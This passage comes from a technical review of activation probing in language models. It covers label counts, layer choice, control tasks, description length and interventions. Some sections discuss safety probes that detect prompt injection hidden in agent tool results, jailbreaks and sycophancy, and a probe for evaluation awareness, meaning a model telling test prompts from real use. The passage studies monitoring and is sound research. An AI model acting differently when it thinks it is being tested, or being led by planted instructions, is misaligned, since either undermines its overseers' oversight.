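For a gap of about 13 percentage points between BERT and a damaged copy of it, this gave an estimate of roughly 22,000 training examples. However, the calculation used 2^32 × 769 as the number of possible probes. The probe has 769 weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, so the correct number is (2^32)^769. This raises the estimate to about 8 million examples, which is far too many to help in planning a study.

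Their direct tests don't depend on the bound. They drew test sets repeatedly and counted how often a significance test detected the difference. For the 13-point gap, 1,024 training and 256 test examples were enough to detect it at least 80 percent of the time. The gap between BERT and GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, was usually 3 to 5 points, and detecting it took 16,384 training and 4,096 test examples. Neighbouring layers often differ by less than that. Passing such a test also doesn't show whether the ranking would reverse with more training labels. With 60 labels, the autoencoder's code really is better than the photograph network, so a bigger test set would only confirm that ranking.

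### A law for labels and model size

Wu and Wei covered a much wider range of label counts in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They wanted to predict how well a probe would do on a new model before collecting labels for that model. They measured a probe's error as 1 − AUROC, where AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an error of 0.

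Public safety datasets were mostly unsuitable because their labels are too easy to guess. On 14 of them, a classifier that saw only words and word pairs reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. In the truth dataset, one text says that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, which is true, and the other says the Marine Corps. In the sycophancy dataset, a user makes such a claim and an assistant agrees with it. The policy violation dataset pairs the same content with a rule it breaks and with one it doesn't. The general harm dataset pairs harmful requests with harmless ones in similar words. The last two datasets hide these requests in jailbreak prompts or in documents that an agent reads. Each dataset has at least a million training examples and 36,000 test examples.

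The experiments used 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and ten label counts from 32 to a million. One of the two probes is a logistic regression on the last token at a single layer. The other, CC++, reads every layer, scores every token and takes the highest smoothed score. CC++ trains for at least 12,000 steps regardless of the number of labels, so stopping too soon is unlikely to explain its poor results with few labels.

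For CC++ on the truth task with the seven Qwen2.5 models, the error with a million labels falls steadily with model size. With N in billions of parameters, they fit

`E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)`

so doubling the size multiplies the error by 0.86. They treat this as the floor and add a term for the number of labels D:

`E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)`, with B = 3,400

The added term corresponds to excess loss but is measured in AUROC. With no labels, the fraction is 1 and the error is at chance level. As D grows, the fraction goes to zero and the error approaches the floor.

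For a model with 7 billion parameters, √N is 2.65 and the floor is 0.098, which is 0.402 below chance. With 100 labels, the fraction of that gap remaining is 3,400/3,665, or 0.93, and the error is about 0.47. With 10,000 labels, the fraction is 0.11 and the error is about 0.14. With a million labels, the fraction is almost zero and the error is about 0.10. A probe trained on 100 labels would therefore suggest that the model hardly represents truth, even though the same kind of probe, trained on the same activations with enough labels, ranks a true–false pair correctly about 90 percent of the time.

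The law fits the 70 measurements only approximately, with a root-mean-square deviation of 0.03 and a maximum of 0.115. It underestimates the error for the 7B model, predicting a value below 0.15 with 10,000 labels, when the measured error falls below 0.15 only at about 16,000.

A probe covers half the distance from chance to the floor when D equals B/√N. Fitted separately for each model, this half-way point falls from 8,200 labels for the 0.5B model to 240 for the 72B model, though not steadily, since the 3B model needs 975 and the 7B model 2,132. The 72B model needs far fewer labels than the 0.5B model even though its CC++ probe has 655,360 weights rather than 21,504. The large-sample rule that excess loss grows with the number of weights doesn't apply with so few examples per weight. It also concerns log loss, whereas AUROC depends only on how the probe orders the examples. The signal in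 the larger models is probably also clearer, so a rough direction is good enough.

The two probes' learning curves also cross. On the 32B model, the last-token probe is better up to about 9,100 labels, and CC++ is better beyond that. Laws fitted only on the smaller models predict a crossing at 9,300. On the 72B model with 32 labels, the last-token probe's AUROC is 0.28 higher than CC++'s. A researcher with few labels could see CC++ perform poorly and wrongly conclude that combining all layers and tokens adds nothing.

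The law has the same form for the other families and tasks, but its constants differ. On the truth task, B ranges from about 400 for Qwen3.5 to 3,400 for Qwen2.5. Wu and Wei also ran the last-token probe on the instruction-tuned versions of the Qwen2.5 models. The error was lower than the law for the base models predicted in all 56 combinations of model and label count, by an average of 0.084. So if a study with few labels finds a property at a layer of the chat model but not at the same layer of the base model, the property may be present in both and only easier for a probe to learn in the chat model.

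### Some properties need more labels than others

The number of labels needed depends on the property at least as much as on the model. For CC++ on Qwen2.5, Wu and Wei report how many it takes to bring the error down to 0.15:

| Property | 0.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 3,200 | 330 | 36 |
| Sycophancy | 210,000 | 1,400 | 440 |
| Prompt injection | 30,000 | 1,600 | 79 |
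| Policy violation | more than a million | 11,000 | 2,800 |
| Truth | more than a million | 16,000 | 790 |
| Jailbreak | more than a million | 61,000 | 1,400 |

If a study of the 7B model used 1,000 labels for every property, its probes would detect harm easily but do much worse on harm inside a jailbreak prompt, even though both labels concern the same kind of request.

Part of the difference between truth and sycophancy may come from how Wu and Wei selected the facts. They kept a fact for the sycophancy dataset only if a small Qwen model correctly classified both its true and its false version. The truth dataset has no such filter, and a probe is unlikely to detect whether a claim is true if the model has no information about it.

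*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) studied why some probes need more training data than others. The experiments trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations to detect three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. On Gemma-3-27B, a typical probe made half its total gain with 22 examples for the first two properties, but needed 164 for instruction-following.

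Within one kind of conversation, instruction-following is no harder for a probe to learn than the other two properties. Checkervarty's test data come in several kinds, such as unjustified refusals and answers that contradict a supplied document. When the probe trained and tested on a single kind, about 7 to 11 examples gave half the gain for all three properties. But instruction-following probes transferred less well between kinds. A probe trained on one kind had an AUROC of 0.80 on the others for instruction-following, compared with 0.98 for high-stakes situations. A mixed training set therefore needs about five times as many examples as one of the same kind as the test data for instruction-following, and about the same number for high-stakes situations.

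This makes it risky to compare the depths at which two properties emerge using the same number of labels for each. A probe trained on 100 examples may be close to its best performance for high-stakes situations but far from it for instruction-following. Instruction-following could then seem to emerge later in the network only because its examples are more varied. Checkervarty used one fixed layer per model and so didn't test this.

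The balance of the labels matters as well as their number. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam detectors on between 1 and 10 spam emails. Using 1,750 normal emails, rather than as many normal emails as spam, raised the AUROC of their five best probes by 0.045 on average. With 50 to 150 spam emails, the extra normal ones no longer helped. They also had a language model write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of spam emails this way helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but increasing it ten or twenty times made the probes worse, perhaps because they learned the style of the generated emails. Probes on larger Qwen3 models usually needed fewer spam emails, in line with Wu and Wei's law, though not at every step up in size.

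### Does the best layer move?

Wu and Wei also ran the last-token probe at every layer of the seven Qwen2.5 models, on the truth task with 100,000 labels. In every model, the best layer was between 64 and 80 percent of the way up (layer 16 of 24 in the smallest, layer 64 of 80 in the largest). Error was higher at the last layer than at the best layer, by 0.084 in the smallest model and 0.018 in the largest. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made practically no difference at the layers they tried, even with a million labels.

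They ran this layer sweep at a single label count, so it can't show whether the best layer changes with the number of labels. In their main experiments, they selected the last-token probe's depth from several options, usually five, in each training run. If the selected depth changed with the number of labels, the published learning curves include the effect of changing layers.

The best choice of token positions to probe depended on the number of labels. One experiment compared a probe on the last token with a probe that learned how much weight to give each of the last 64 tokens. With 100 labels, the last-token probe had lower error in all three models tested, by 0.028 to 0.065, but with 10,000 labels the learned weights had lower error, by 0.025 to 0.046. The switch came at 316 labels for the 32B model, 1,000 for the 7B model and 3,162 for the 1.5B model. This is probably because the position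 weights also have to be learned from the labels, and a few examples aren't enough to estimate them well. A researcher using 100 labels might conclude that the model gathers its information about whether a sentence is true at the final token, while the same experiment with 10,000 labels would show that earlier tokens add useful information.

The ELMo experiment is the only direct evidence here that layers can behave the same way, and it is modest. It tested one task on one old model with three layers, and the best layer changed when measured by description length but not when measured by loss. Studies of newer models mostly vary labels and layers separately. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether the last tool result an agent read contains a planted instruction. With all their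 training data (about 25,000 examples for GLM-5.2), the best layer was 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, 18 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B and 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2. They chose these layers by their scores on the test data, so the peak scores are somewhat optimistic.

They also varied the amount of training data for the probe on Qwen3-8B and found that 256 examples gave an AUROC of 0.909 on new kinds of attack. With few examples, the AUROC on the training data rose quickly while the AUROC on new attacks lagged. Their standard recipe runs through the data five times in batches of 64. If they used it here too, the probe with 256 examples took only 20 steps, so it had too few steps as well as too few examples.

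One of their results suggests that the training data can affect the choice of layer. For Qwen3-8B, they report layer 25 for probes trained on English or Chinese alone, and layer 34 for a probe trained on both. But joint training changes the mix of examples and perhaps their number, so the result isn't clear evidence that label count has an effect.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that the best layer in Llama-3.1-8B depends on the behaviour and the dataset. Their deception data had 306 pairs, while the sycophancy probes had 1,368 examples of each class, so the number of labels could explain some of the difference in the best layer.

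Wu and Wei's formula gives an idea of what might happen between layers. Suppose that each layer has its own floor F and half-way point D₀:

`E(D) = F + (0.5 − F) × D₀ / (D₀ + D)`

This is an inference, because they fitted the law across models, not layers. Models with a lower floor tend to have a lower half-way point. If layers follow the same pattern, layer 12 of some model might have a floor of 0.30 and a half-way point of 8,000 labels, and layer 20 a floor of 0.10 and a half-way point of 500. If the property counts as present once the error is below 0.4, layer 20 passes with about 170 labels, while layer 12 needs more than 8,000. A researcher with 1,000 labels would therefore be right that layer 20 is better but would place the onset too late.

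The better layer may instead need more labels to learn from, as ELMo's layer 2 did compared with layer 0. For example, if layer 12 has an error floor of 0.20 and a half-way point of 200 labels, and layer 20 has a floor of 0.10 and a half-way point of 2,000, then with 1,000 labels the error is 0.25 at layer 12 and 0.37 at layer 20. With 10,000 labels, the errors are 0.21 and 0.17. The curves cross at 5,200 labels, and with fewer labels than that, accuracy appears to peak too early in the network.

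The published constants don't show which of these cases applies to a given model. Even if the formula does hold for layers, it is too imprecise to settle close comparisons. It is typically off by 0.03 between Qwen2.5 models, and the best and last layers of the 32B model differ in error by only 0.025.

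## Checks that tell a weak probe from a missing signal

A probe may score badly at a layer because the layer lacks the property or because the probe is undertrained, and the score alone doesn't show which. Researchers designed most standard checks to catch probes that score well because they learned the task from their labels. These checks mostly miss undertraining, and one of them can favor undertrained probes.

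### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes that label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. To build the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one random tag, so "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appears. They trained the same kind of probe on these arbitrary tags and tested it on new sentences. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying the word and remembering its tag.

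`selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task`

On layer 1 of ELMo, probes with almost the same accuracy had very different selectivity:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Control tasks detect when a probe can score well by memorising words. The large neural network could reach 92.8 percent this way, so its 97.3 percent on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

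Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on layer 1 only because the word is easier to identify there, and knowing the word is a strong clue to its part of speech.

### Random labels

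In a control task, each word keeps the same random label, so what the probe memorises about a word carries over to new sentences. If every example gets its own random label instead, even the most powerful probe scores at chance on new data. Barez and colleagues describe control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs, which doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained linear probes for four concepts, such as ambition and envy, at every layer of seven models. As a control, they randomised either the labels or the text that produced the activations, then tested the probes on the original data. Accuracy fell to about 50 percent at all layers. They take this as evidence that the probes don't learn the concepts themselves, but any probe would have fallen to 50 percent, because neither kind of training data linked text to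 label. The control can therefore reveal little besides a scoring mistake.

Their results also include a likely case of undertraining that the random controls missed. For ambition at layer 1 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a probe on all 896 numbers was 69 percent accurate, while a probe on 80 combinations of those numbers was 74 percent accurate. The full probe can represent anything the small one can, so it probably had too few training examples or steps. At layers 15 and 24 the full probe was the more accurate of the two, at 89 percent on both layers. Between layers 1 and 24, accuracy rises 20 points for the full probes and 11 for the small ones, so the full probes exaggerate how much clearer the concept becomes with depth.

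Random labels are more useful when they preserve a known shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe predicts whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from earlier positions work more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the paper's main layers scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, with a mean AUROC gain of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they use some information besides position.

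*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs, ten times for each of three model seeds, and gives the control probes the same capacity and training budget as the real ones. Control accuracy stayed at the level achievable from position alone, with no pattern across layers. Nearly all the real probes were close to perfect, except for a transformer probe on the S₃ task, which had an accuracy of 0.938. The control can't show whether that probe was too weak or the layer lacked some of the signal, because probes trained on shuffled labels score at baseline however well they are trained.

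### Untrained models and the embedding layer

A second kind of baseline keeps the real labels and changes the representation. Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's upper layers with untrained ones, keeping its trained word vectors. A linear probe still reached 96.3 percent on parts of speech, against 96.6 percent for the real layer 2. The information the probe reads from the untrained layers cannot have come from training those layers. Selectivity was much lower on the untrained version (20.6 against 31.4), so they conclude that the probe relies less on word identity at the real layer 2.

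The embedding layer, which holds each token's vector before any processing, gives a baseline for what the words alone reveal. Abdelwahab and colleagues detected ambition with 87 percent accuracy using Llama-3-8B's embeddings, averaged over the tokens of a passage. Their probe on the last token's vector reached 91 percent at layer 15. Most of the information a probe needs for short passages is therefore present before the model has combined any words, which the random labels did not show.

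*Character Information in Language Models* tests whether 16 models represent facts about a word's spelling. At the word's own tokens, about 70 percent of the signal was already in the embedding. The paper measures this signal as the probe's advantage over a word-only baseline, the best prediction from simple properties of the word such as its length and set of letters. This baseline is stricter than guessing the most common answer, and the choice between them can change the conclusion. When the authors removed the question about a word's last letter from the prompt, the probe at the final token kept half of its advantage over guessing the most common answer, but none of its advantage over the word-only baseline.

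Undertraining can make these baselines misleading. If the probe on layer 12 is trained on too few labels, it may be no more accurate than a probe on the embeddings or on an untrained model, and the layer will seem to add nothing.

### Selectivity can favour a weak probe

Too little training lowers accuracy on both the real and the control task, but often by different amounts. A probe may learn a general rule about verbs from a few examples, but it has to learn arbitrary tags word by word. Suppose a fully trained probe scores 97 percent on the real tags and 92 on the control, and a half-trained one scores 94 and 60. Selectivity rises from 5 to 34 points even though the probe is worse. Hewitt and Liang list smaller training sets among the ways to make a part-of-speech probe more selective.

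*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) compares two ordinary probes with a method that trains a prefix so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. The prefix is a sequence of artificial vectors placed before the text. The paper also tests each method on an untrained GPT-2. For comparison, always guessing the most common tag gives 12.58 percent accuracy.

| Method | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity | Real tags, untrained model |
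|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 |
| Neural network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 |

Selectivity favors logistic regression, the least accurate method, and ranks prompting last. Prompting comes first under the untrained-model baseline because it learns almost nothing from an untrained model. Li and colleagues traced the conflict to the assumption behind control tasks that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Prompting scored 74.48 percent on the control tags with the trained GPT-2 but 7.66 percent with the untrained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily the word can be identified from the model's vectors, which also changes from layer to layer.

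Pimentel and colleagues object to selectivity. The ideal probe for a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training, so maximising selectivity means choosing a probe that is bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, because it is part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang had pointed out that their neural network probe often misread as plural singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company's name, and that the linear probe did so less. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more complex probes make fewer errors overall and so are less likely to mislead.

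One reply is that Hewitt and Liang ask for high accuracy as well as high selectivity, a condition that the logistic regression on GPT-2 arguably fails. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* defends selectivity more formally. If one uses loss instead of accuracy, then

`control loss − real loss = I(T; R) + D_control − D_real + constant`

where I(T; R) is the information the representation R holds about the real label T, and each D is the average divergence between a probe's predictions and the true distribution. If both probes fall short by the same amount, the two errors cancel. If the control probe falls short by 0.9 bits and the real one by 0.1, the difference in loss is 0.8 bits too high. The derivation thus supports selectivity only for probes that are equally well trained on both tasks, which is the condition that a small budget breaks.

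The same paper compares selectivity with the measure Pimentel and colleagues prefer, the gain over a probe on a randomised representation. It reports that the two "highly agree" across more than 10,000 probe settings, but their rank correlations are only 0.09 to 0.16 in the three languages tested. The paper counts this as agreement because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same measure correlate just as weakly. A more natural conclusion is that none of these measures ranks probe settings reliably. Selectivity is a sensible check on a converged probe, but a poor guide to how much training a probe needs.

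### Description length

Final accuracy can hide how much data a probe needed to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by treating probing as compression. Two people both have the activations, and one has to send the labels to the other in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block without a probe. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block, and they repeat this until no labels are left. The better the probe predicts a block, the fewer bits it takes. The online code length is

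`L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(y_j | h_j)`

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels. The sum covers every later label y_j with its activation h_j, and each label uses the latest probe trained before it was sent.

In this invented example, a yes-or-no property has 1,600 labels:

| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Bits per label, layer 12 | Bits per label, layer 20 |
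|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total bits | | 710 | 450 |

A standard test of the last probe would give both layers a loss of 0.2 bits, but the code for layer 12 is 260 bits longer because its probes needed more labels to reach that loss.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment, measuring code length as well as accuracy. On ELMo's embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the control tags than on the real ones (96.3 against 93.7 percent), but the control tags needed a longer code (302 kilobits against 173). Accuracy was higher for the control tags in eight of ten probe settings, but their code was never shorter. Code length was also more consistent across random seeds. Accuracy was higher at layer 1 than at layer 2 with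 one seed (97.48 against 97.31 percent) but lower with another (97.38 against 97.48). The code was clearly shorter for layer 1 with all five seeds.

Code length also separates trained from untrained models better than accuracy does. In a second set of part-of-speech experiments, layer 1 of ELMo beat an untrained version by only about two points of accuracy, but its code was 192 kilobits long, compared with 294 for the untrained version.

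Small differences in code length are still unreliable. Voita and Titov also computed a second code, which includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. They report that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on all seven of their tasks, which is true for the second code. But the online code is slightly shorter for layer 2 on two of the tasks, named entities (26 against 27 kilobits) and relations between nouns (8.6 against 8.8).

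The losses on individual blocks are more useful than the total for finding undertrained probes. In the invented example, layer 20's loss is the same in the last two blocks, but layer 12's falls from 0.5 to 0.2 bits and may well fall further. With more labels, the two learning curves could cross and layer 12 could turn out to be the better layer. The total also can't distinguish too few labels from too few training steps, because stopping a run early raises the loss on every block.

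### Conditional probing

Subtracting the embedding layer's score from a later layer's can hide what the later layer adds. Suppose the later layer records whether an ambiguous word such as "love" is a noun or a verb in its sentence, but has lost the parts of speech of unambiguous words. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this layer scores lower than one on the embeddings, making the difference negative.

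Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the probe both vectors. With B for the word's embedding and h for its vector at the layer under study, they train one probe on the two joined together and another on B joined to zeros:

`conditional information = loss with [B; 0] − loss with [B; h]`

Conditional probing measures what a layer adds to the embedding, without penalizing the layer for information it has dropped. In RoBERTa, a later version of BERT with twelve layers above the embeddings, simple subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already in the embeddings decays, while the part that depends on context lasts much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, both methods gave the same trend.

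The results also help answer Hewitt and Liang's question of whether ELMo's layer 1 beats layer 2 at part-of-speech tagging only because word identity is easier to read from it. Simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the embeddings for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The gap narrows from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so easier access to word identity explains part of layer 1's lead but not all of it. Ranking the layers by selectivity, which put layer 2 ahead, overcorrected for this.

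Hewitt and colleagues state that they are not concerned with how many examples a probe needs, since training is supposed to find the best probe in the family. The number of examples matters when data is limited, because the probe on [B; h] has twice as many useful weights as the probe on [B; 0]. By the d/(2n) rule, with 10,000 labels, the 4,096 extra weights add about 0.2 nats of excess loss to the probe on [B; h] alone, which makes the layer seem to add less information than it does. A linear probe can always ignore h, so the true conditional information is never negative. If the estimate is clearly below zero, the probe on [B; h] is undertrained.

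### Linear and non-linear probes by layer

Fitting both a linear probe and a small neural network at every layer can show whether the linear probe is too simple. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, did this for 25 models and six languages. Their probes predicted a word's lemma (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense. The linear probes' accuracy on lemmas started at 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers and declined with depth, in one model from 0.9 to 0.3. The neural networks' accuracy fell less. On inflection, both kinds of probe stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 in most cases. Li and Subramani conclude that models store word identity in a form that becomes less linear with depth, and inflection in a linear form throughout.

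Their linear probe is a ridge regression, which has an exact solution, so too few training steps can't explain its decline. Too few examples per lemma could contribute, since there are thousands of lemmas. The penalty could also contribute, because they fixed it at 0.01 for every layer. A fixed penalty shrinks the weights less when the activations are larger, and activations often grow with depth. The two probes also differ in their loss function and regularisation, so the gap between them doesn't measure non-linearity alone.

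When a non-linear probe fails to beat a linear one, the result proves little unless the non-linear probe's training has been checked. Li and Subramani's random forests, which combine many decision trees, scored only 0.65 to 0.90 on inflection and did worse in later layers. Someone who had used only the forests would have reported that inflection fades in those layers, even though the linear probe could still read it easily there.

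### Choosing the best layer

In *Character Information in Language Models*, reporting the best of many noisy layers inflated accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019, and the inflation was no larger in deeper models. However, the choice of layer wasn't fully independent of the test, because the probes used to choose it were trained partly on the test words.

Using too few words did far more damage in the same project. With a pool of about 100 words, and test words kept out of training, a probe for a word's most frequent letter scored 0.358, barely above the 0.309 from guessing the most common answer. With 6,000 words, it scored 0.845, compared with 0.256 from guessing. The runs also differed in number of examples and layers covered, so the comparison isn't exact. But the first result looks just like a missing signal, and choosing the layer more carefully would not have corrected it.

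Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for a direction in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that separates test prompts from real use. For each of six training sets, they picked the layer, out of 80, with the highest AUROC on one dataset and reported the score on that same dataset. One probe scored 0.816 at layer 23, compared with 0.517 for random directions at that layer, and this gap is much too wide to come from choosing the best layer. Their claim that later layers encode the distinction less clearly is weaker. They cite a score of 0.642 at layer 71, but that probe came from a different training set, for which layer 71 was the best of the 80. A comparison of layers should use the same training set for every layer.

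### A procedure for finding undertrained readouts

For a readout that produces words, the first thing to check is that it reproduces the model's own output at the last layer. An early version of the code for *Character Information in Language Models* normalised the last vector twice, which changed the model's apparent answer on 7 percent of examples in the median case. After that, these steps test for undertraining itself:

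1. Plot the loss on held-out data for every layer, once against the number of examples and once against the number of training steps. It is a bad sign if the curve is still falling at any layer near the emergence threshold, or if the curves of two layers are still closing on each other. A learning rate that shrinks to zero flattens any curve, so the points should come from separate runs of different lengths. In the sweep by *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, stopping before about 24,000 steps could harm a part-of-speech probe, and training for much longer helped little.

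2. Double the number of examples, then separately double the number of steps, and find the emergence layer again. If it moves, the original budget was too small. Even if it stays put, the change in loss is informative. With plenty of data, excess loss is roughly proportional to 1/n, so the drop from doubling the examples is about as large as the excess that remains. If layer 16 falls from 0.80 to 0.72 bits, its best loss is probably near 0.64, and it would pass a threshold of 0.7 that it now fails. When examples are scarce relative to weights, this estimate tends to come out too low.

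3. Compare the trained readout with an exact or fully converged solution. A standard solver can fit a logistic probe with the same penalty to convergence, and a tuned lens can be set against a linear regression onto the final layer. If the solver reaches a clearly lower training loss for the same probe, the original run stopped too soon. Held-out loss then shows whether stopping early did any harm, since it sometimes helps. A smaller family that beats a larger one containing it, as in the Qwen2.5-0.5B example, is also a warning.

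4. Fit a readout that has only an offset and ignores the activations. A full readout with a higher held-out loss than this one is undertrained, because it could have learned to ignore them too. For a tuned lens, also train the offset with the matrix fixed at the identity. If the full lens does no better, training has probably not changed the matrix in any useful way, which may be what happened in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

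5. Measure marginal bias, the gap between the readout's average probabilities and the model's. Several bits of it in a tuned lens would suggest that even the offset is poorly trained. For a linear probe, the comparison is with the label frequencies, and there is an exact test. If the offset has no penalty, a converged probe's average probability for each label equals that label's share of the training data. Any mismatch means that training is unfinished, though a match doesn't prove that it is complete.

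6. Repeat the fit with different random seeds and different samples of the data. A best layer that changes between runs, as with the accuracies of ELMo's layers 1 and 2, is not a finding. A logistic probe with a penalty has only one minimum, so if runs on identical data disagree, they have not converged.

7. Choose the layer on one part of the data and report its score on another, with no overlap in words, topics or templates. The choice is unreliable if the score drops by more than the difference between the leading layers, or if each part of the data favours a different layer.

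8. Report an interval of layers. For emergence measured by held-out loss, the upper end is the first layer that passes the threshold as measured, since undertraining can only make emergence look later, apart from test noise. The lower end is the first layer whose estimated best loss from step 2 would pass. If layer 20 is the first to pass as measured and layer 16 the first by its estimated best loss, the result is "layers 16 to 20". For a claim about the best layer, the interval should include every layer that comes first in some of the runs. If it covers half the network, the experiment can't support a claim about depth.

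## Interventions that test whether the model uses what a readout finds

A readout can pass all of these checks and still give the wrong layer. Undertraining tends to make predictions seem to emerge too late, but a fully trained readout can make them seem to emerge too early. It may find information in the residual stream that no later layer uses, or work out an answer from hints that the model combines only in later layers. More training data doesn't help, because a better-fitted readout is better at both. Researchers therefore change the activations and measure the effect on the model's output.

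### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the grammatical properties that probes find in it. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and deleted from every vector the directions that the probe reads. They repeated this with a new probe each time, until a probe did at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. If BERT then predicted words much worse than it did after losing the same number of random directions, they concluded that it had been using the property.

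The table gives the results for the last layer of a BERT model with a width of 768. Before any deletion, the model predicts about 94 percent of words correctly, since the words are in its input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Directions deleted | Word accuracy, random deletion | Word accuracy, property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
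| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe detects the start of a phrase far better than guessing does, but deleting that information at this layer doesn't hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the harm caused by deleting the property, though six is too few to establish much. The result for grammatical relations is also weak evidence that the model uses them, because deleting 738 of 768 directions at random does almost as much harm as deleting that information.

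When Elazar and colleagues deleted properties from earlier layers, the deletions often did the most damage at layers other than those where probes were most accurate. When the word was masked, as in BERT's training, deleting its 12-tag part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read the part of speech accurately only towards the last layers. When the word was visible, probes were more than 80 percent accurate at every layer, so their accuracy would not have singled out layer 11, where deletion did the most damage, a drop of 41 points.

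A small effect doesn't prove that a property is unused, because later layers may rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Undertrained probes can also hide a property's use, because the procedure deletes only what its probes detect. A probe trained on too few labels may score at chance on new data while the property is still there. The deletion then stops too soon, and the model seems not to need the property.

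### Features behind a probe

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which parts of a network contribute to a probe's score. They approximated the non-attention part of each layer as a sum of learned directions, called sparse features, only a few of which are active at once. They then worked backwards from the probe's score and from the model's next token to find the features that produced each.

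In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that fed only the toxicity probe cut the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the next token. Removing the features that fed only the next token changed that token on every prompt but lowered the probe's score only to 101.8. Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing output are separate computations.

Leaving the next token unchanged when the probe-only features are removed does not show that the model makes no use of what the probe finds. Those features were chosen because they were absent from the next token's graph, so the result is partly built into the selection. Removing the features common to both graphs cut the toxicity score further, to 36.5, and changed 38 percent of the tokens. For a truthfulness probe, removing even the probe-only features changed 25 percent. The next token is also a narrow test of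 use, since a model could respond to a toxic quotation ten words later.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) supports a more moderate version of the claim. It finds that the features most aligned with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B overlap by only about 12 percent with those the model relies on. Removing features in the overlap flipped up to 27 percent of outputs, compared with 6 percent for probe-aligned features outside the overlap and 1 percent for random features. So some of what the probe reads affects the output, but the probe's weights don't show which part.

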